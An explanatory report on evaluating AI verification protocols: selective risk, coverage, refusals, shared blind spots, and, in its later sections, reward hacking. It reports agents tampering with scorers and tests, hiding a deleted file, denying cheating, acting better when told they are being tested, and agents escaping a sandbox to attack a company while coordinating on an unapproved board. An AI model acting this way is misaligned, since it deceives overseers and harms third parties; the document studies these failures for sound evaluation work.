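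An agent that returns to a checkpoint needs a record of what it has already done to the outside world. Without one, it may repeat a payment, a problem Wang and colleagues note in current checkpoint systems. Knowing why the previous attempt failed also helps. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a controller that compares a diagnosis with the record of the run. If the controller confirms the failure, it returns the agents to the point where the failure began and gives them specific guidance for the next attempt.

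## Do these protocols remove errors or only hide an unreliable model?

They do both. A good check removes many wrong answers before they reach users. But it does not change the model, which keeps making the same mistakes, and these get through wherever the check is weak or missing. A single accuracy score cannot show how serious this problem is.

### A thousand requests

Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests and gets 200 wrong, an underlying error rate of 20%. A checker stops 90% of the wrong answers and mistakenly stops 5% of the right ones.

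| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the checker | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Released | 760 | 20 | 780 |

coverage = 780 ÷ 1,000 = 78%

selective risk = 20 ÷ 780 = 2.6%

Now suppose users start sending a different kind of request. The model is wrong just as often, but the checker catches only half of the wrong answers. The system releases 760 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so selective risk rises to 100 ÷ 860, or 11.6%. Coverage also rises, from 78% to 86%, so an operator who tracked only coverage would think the system had improved.

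The model's own error rate is 20% in both cases. It still matters to people who see only the released answers, because it determines how much they lose when the checker gets worse:

| Underlying error rate | Selective risk if the checker catches 90% | If it catches 50% | With no checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 5% |

Pairing the weak checker with a model that is wrong 5% of the time is about as safe as pairing the strong checker with a model that is wrong 20% of the time.

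### The case for judging the whole system

Engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Some computer memory stores extra bits so the hardware can find and correct a flipped bit, and airliners carry several flight computers in case one fails. Passengers care how often the aircraft fails rather than how often one of its computers does, and by the same reasoning, users of the system above should care about the 2.6%, not the 20%.

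This defence holds for some protocols. MAKER made more than a million correct moves using a model that sometimes misread the list of disks. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is proved, regardless of the model's earlier failed attempts. Protocols that run code or supply information do more than filter answers, because they help the model produce correct ones it would otherwise have missed. Running code did this for GPT-5.6 Sol on the deepest Boolean circuits.

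The comparison with engineering is weaker in two respects. First, engineers can usually measure how often a part fails and how often two parts fail together, but these rates are harder to measure for a language model because users keep sending it requests that nobody has tested. Second, a model trained against a checker can learn which errors the checker will miss, while a memory chip doesn't learn this about its error-correcting code.

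### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, measures how reliable models are by themselves. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a family, with four attempts per question.

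The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 attempts right for only 85.8% of the families.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
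| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. As a result, it gets all 16 attempts at a question right much more often than the roughly 70% (0.978¹⁶) expected if its errors were independent. Voting would hardly help it for the same reason. With four tries instead of one, its chance of producing at least one right answer rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Flash-Lite's chance rises by 15 points, so a protocol that could pick out its right answers would help it much more. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

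The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not test them on repeats or variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

More reasoning can lower the underlying error rate, at least for some tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting went from low to high, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families it got fully right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. For vision families, the share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. About 73% of all the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, which longer reasoning does little to correct.

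### Declining more requests

The simplest way to make a system look reliable is to have it answer fewer requests. Suppose the operator of the first system makes its checker stricter, so the checker stops 99% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. The system now releases 320 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Its selective risk falls to 0.6%, about a quarter of what it was, but it withholds answers to 678 of the 1,000 requests, including 480 that the model had answered correctly. Those 678 requests must then be handled another way or left unanswered.

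Yu and colleagues warn that a cautious system can seem reliable because it passes almost everything on to people. They recommend setting limits for coverage and selective risk before the evaluation. Almost any system could pass if the limits were chosen afterwards. In their example, a system answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 wrong, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.5%. It would satisfy an operator who requires at least 55% coverage and at most 0.6% risk, but not one who can accept only 0.2% risk. If no setting satisfies both limits, the system isn't fit for that use.

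Strict rules can be worthwhile when a system can try again, as in Moshkov and colleagues' search for proofs, but a medical or legal service that withheld four out of five correct answers would be of little use.

Scores also depend on how evaluators count refusals. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts. Its score for whole families was 63.0%, but it would have been 67.4% if refusals and the few other attempts that ended without an answer had counted as correct. Leaving those attempts out of the score would hide them too.

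### Repairing the answer but not the reasoning

A protocol can correct an answer and leave the faulty reasoning in place. In the remainder problem, a program can correct the answer while the trace still contains the wrong remainder for 1024. This does no harm if the system discards the trace. But if an agent saves that remainder in its notes and uses it in a later task, the error returns where nobody may be checking for it. Yu and colleagues describe medical systems that criticise and rewrite finished answers. This can improve what patients or doctors see without repairing the original reasoning.

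To measure this risk, Yu and colleagues propose counting how often an error is likely to affect later work before anyone corrects it. Suppose three agents can read a false note, each has a 50% chance of using it, and there is a 20% chance that a check corrects the note before each use. The expected number of harmful uses is

3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2

Raising the chance of correction to 60% halves this to 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often agents reuse ordinary stored errors.

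Existing safeguards for agents' memory also have gaps. A-MAC scores how trustworthy a new memory is partly by how many of its words overlap with the conversation it came from, but a false sentence can share most of its words with a true one. TrustMem uses a language model to check each update against the source text and the old memory, which is a problem if the old memory was already wrong. In tests of MemClaw, a shared memory service, a filter meant to keep out near-duplicates could reject a correction before it reached the part of the system that looks for contradictions, leaving the error in place.

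Correcting the stored note also leaves in place the summaries, messages and actions based on the old version. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that a test of recovery should check everything that used the false claim, not just the stored note.

### Blind spots that models share

A second model adds little protection if it fails on the same requests as the first. *Humanity's First Exam* provides evidence that this happens with models from different companies. Its questions are grouped into families of four that test the same skill. In 122 families, at least two of the 18 models failed, and in 83 of these, a single question accounted for at least half of all failed attempts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models failed that question in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined.

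A panel of these models would probably approve the wrong answer to that variant, whichever companies they came from. Their errors may overlap less in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that earlier models from the same companies had got wrong. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one, but counting the differences between a picture and a description requires seeing the picture correctly in either case.

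*CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with those of people in psychology experiments, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well or badly on the same experiments, so replacing one with the other would probably not close the gap with people. This is weaker evidence about checking, because the benchmark measures how closely a model's responses resemble human ones, not whether they are correct.

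Shared blind spots can also distort evaluation. Yu and colleagues give the example of HaluMem, a benchmark of agents' memory that uses GPT-4o both to answer questions and to score the answers. People checked the dataset's quality, but a high score from GPT-4o on its own answer is not independent evidence that the answer is true.

### Satisfying the checker instead of the task

Reward hacking occurs when a model passes a check without achieving the task's intended goal. For example, a programming agent might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Developers often use the same kinds of checkers in training as in finished systems, so training can teach a model to exploit the checks meant to catch its errors.

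Suppose developers train the model in the first example against its checker, and the checker then accepts 90% of its answers instead of 78%. If the 120 additional answers are all correct, selective risk falls to 20 ÷ 900, or 2.2%. If they are all wrong, it rises to 140 ÷ 900, or 15.6%. The acceptance rate is the same either way, so the developers can find out what the model has learned only by checking the accepted answers independently.

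*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, cheated substantially more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks. This supports the idea that training against a checker encourages cheating, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

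More recent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test runs 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

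| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat on this test, so current training does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Small differences between models mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

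A low rate might also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. It is a reason to distrust any cheating rate that comes only from obvious tests, though it does not show that models recognised Gray Swan's scenarios.

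Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a dependable check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. In July 2026, cheating also caused harm outside a test. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

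Researchers disagree about how well other checks detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) let programming agents cheat by writing the test answers into their code or editing the test files. They compared hidden tests, a model judge and a program that looks for edited test files with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests added very little. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) argues that both model judges and human inspection may be unreliable. The benchmark therefore plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. The resulting count is dependable for the planted shortcuts, though an agent could still find others.

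Another approach is to make the check harder to exploit. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight kinds of flaw that recur in agent benchmarks and turned them into a checklist for designers. They argue that designers should build security into benchmarks from the start, because leading models exploit scoring flaws even when they haven't been overfitted to the benchmark.

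Catching a cheat may not be enough if other agents can still see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When agents learned that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat.

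Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied it even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a different problem given later, with an empty shared record, the cheating rate was still 70% among agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. A checker that rejects bad work but leaves it in the shared record can therefore raise the agents' underlying error rate. Deleting the rejected work, or keeping it where only the checker can read it, would stop cheats from spreading this way.

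### When people trust the label

The benefit of a protocol also depends on what people do with its results. Return to the 1,000 requests, and suppose a reviewer who reads an answer catches 90% of errors, whether or not the checker would have caught them. The table shows how many wrong answers remain:

| | Familiar requests | New kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything, no checker | 20 | 20 |
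| Checker only, nobody reads the released answers | 20 | 100 |
| Checker, then reviewer reads the released answers | 2 | 10 |

If the reviewer stops reading answers because they are labeled "verified", the checker saves work on familiar requests but does not reduce errors. On the new kind of request, users get five times as many wrong answers as they would with the reviewer alone. If the reviewer keeps reading, the protocol removes 90% of the errors the reviewer would miss on familiar requests and 50% on the new kind.

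Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid, and a good reputation can cause it just as a label can. peralice was at first surprised by how honest Claude Fable 5.2 seemed on another set of tests. After skimming the runs that the graders had marked as cheating, peralice suspected that the graders had bugs. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its solutions, which materially changed what the solutions did.

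Researchers could measure the effect of a label by giving two groups of reviewers the same answers with the same planted errors, marking the answers as verified for only one group, and comparing how many errors each group finds. They should also vary how specific the label is, because a reviewer can work out what remains to be checked from "A program ran these 12 tests" but not from "verified."

### What a fair evaluation reports

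A fair evaluation has to rule out several ways in which a protocol can appear to work better than it does. Published studies already show how to measure each of them:

| What to report | What it reveals | A study that reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Results with and without the protocol at equal cost | Whether the gain comes from the protocol or just from more computation | Huang and colleagues, who gave voting and debate the same number of responses |
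| Coverage and selective risk | Whether the system makes fewer errors only because it answers less | Zhang and colleagues, for models that can decline |
| False alarms | How much correct work the checker stops | Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, for citation checkers |
| Repeated trials | Whether a success was luck | Kelly and colleagues, across runs and variants |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Whether the check works beyond the cases used to develop it | Moshkov and colleagues, whose system entered a new olympiad |
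| An independent audit of accepted outputs | Which errors the checker missed | Shao and colleagues, whose model's proofs mathematicians marked |

Moshkov and colleagues report both wrong proofs that were accepted and correct proofs that were rejected, and the olympiad's official graders marked the final submissions. But the competition was a single trial with six problems, and the larger test used models instead of people to judge which proofs were correct.

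It is easy to overlook how much computation a protocol uses. If it makes ten model calls per request, it should be compared with the best use of ten calls without it, such as a vote among ten samples. Rahman and colleagues compared runs that Scout had selected from several attempts with a single run by Claude Opus 4.6. The complete system did better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Scout and how much from having several attempts to choose from.

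The audit has to include accepted outputs, as the grading by Kelly and colleagues illustrates. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 re-examined those marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct, so the grader seldom rejected a good answer. But re-examining only the failures could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted, and those errors matter most when a checker decides what to release.

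Yu and colleagues add that existing benchmarks rarely test alternatives to answering, such as asking for clarification, calling in an expert or undoing an action. These alternatives matter because a system that recognises its uncertainty but acts anyway still exposes people to its errors.

A small audit of accepted outputs can detect a serious failure. In the example at the start, a random sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about 3 errors if the requests were familiar and about 12 if they were of the new kind. But the sample has to come from current requests, because an audit done before the requests changed would only show the earlier error rate of 2.6%.
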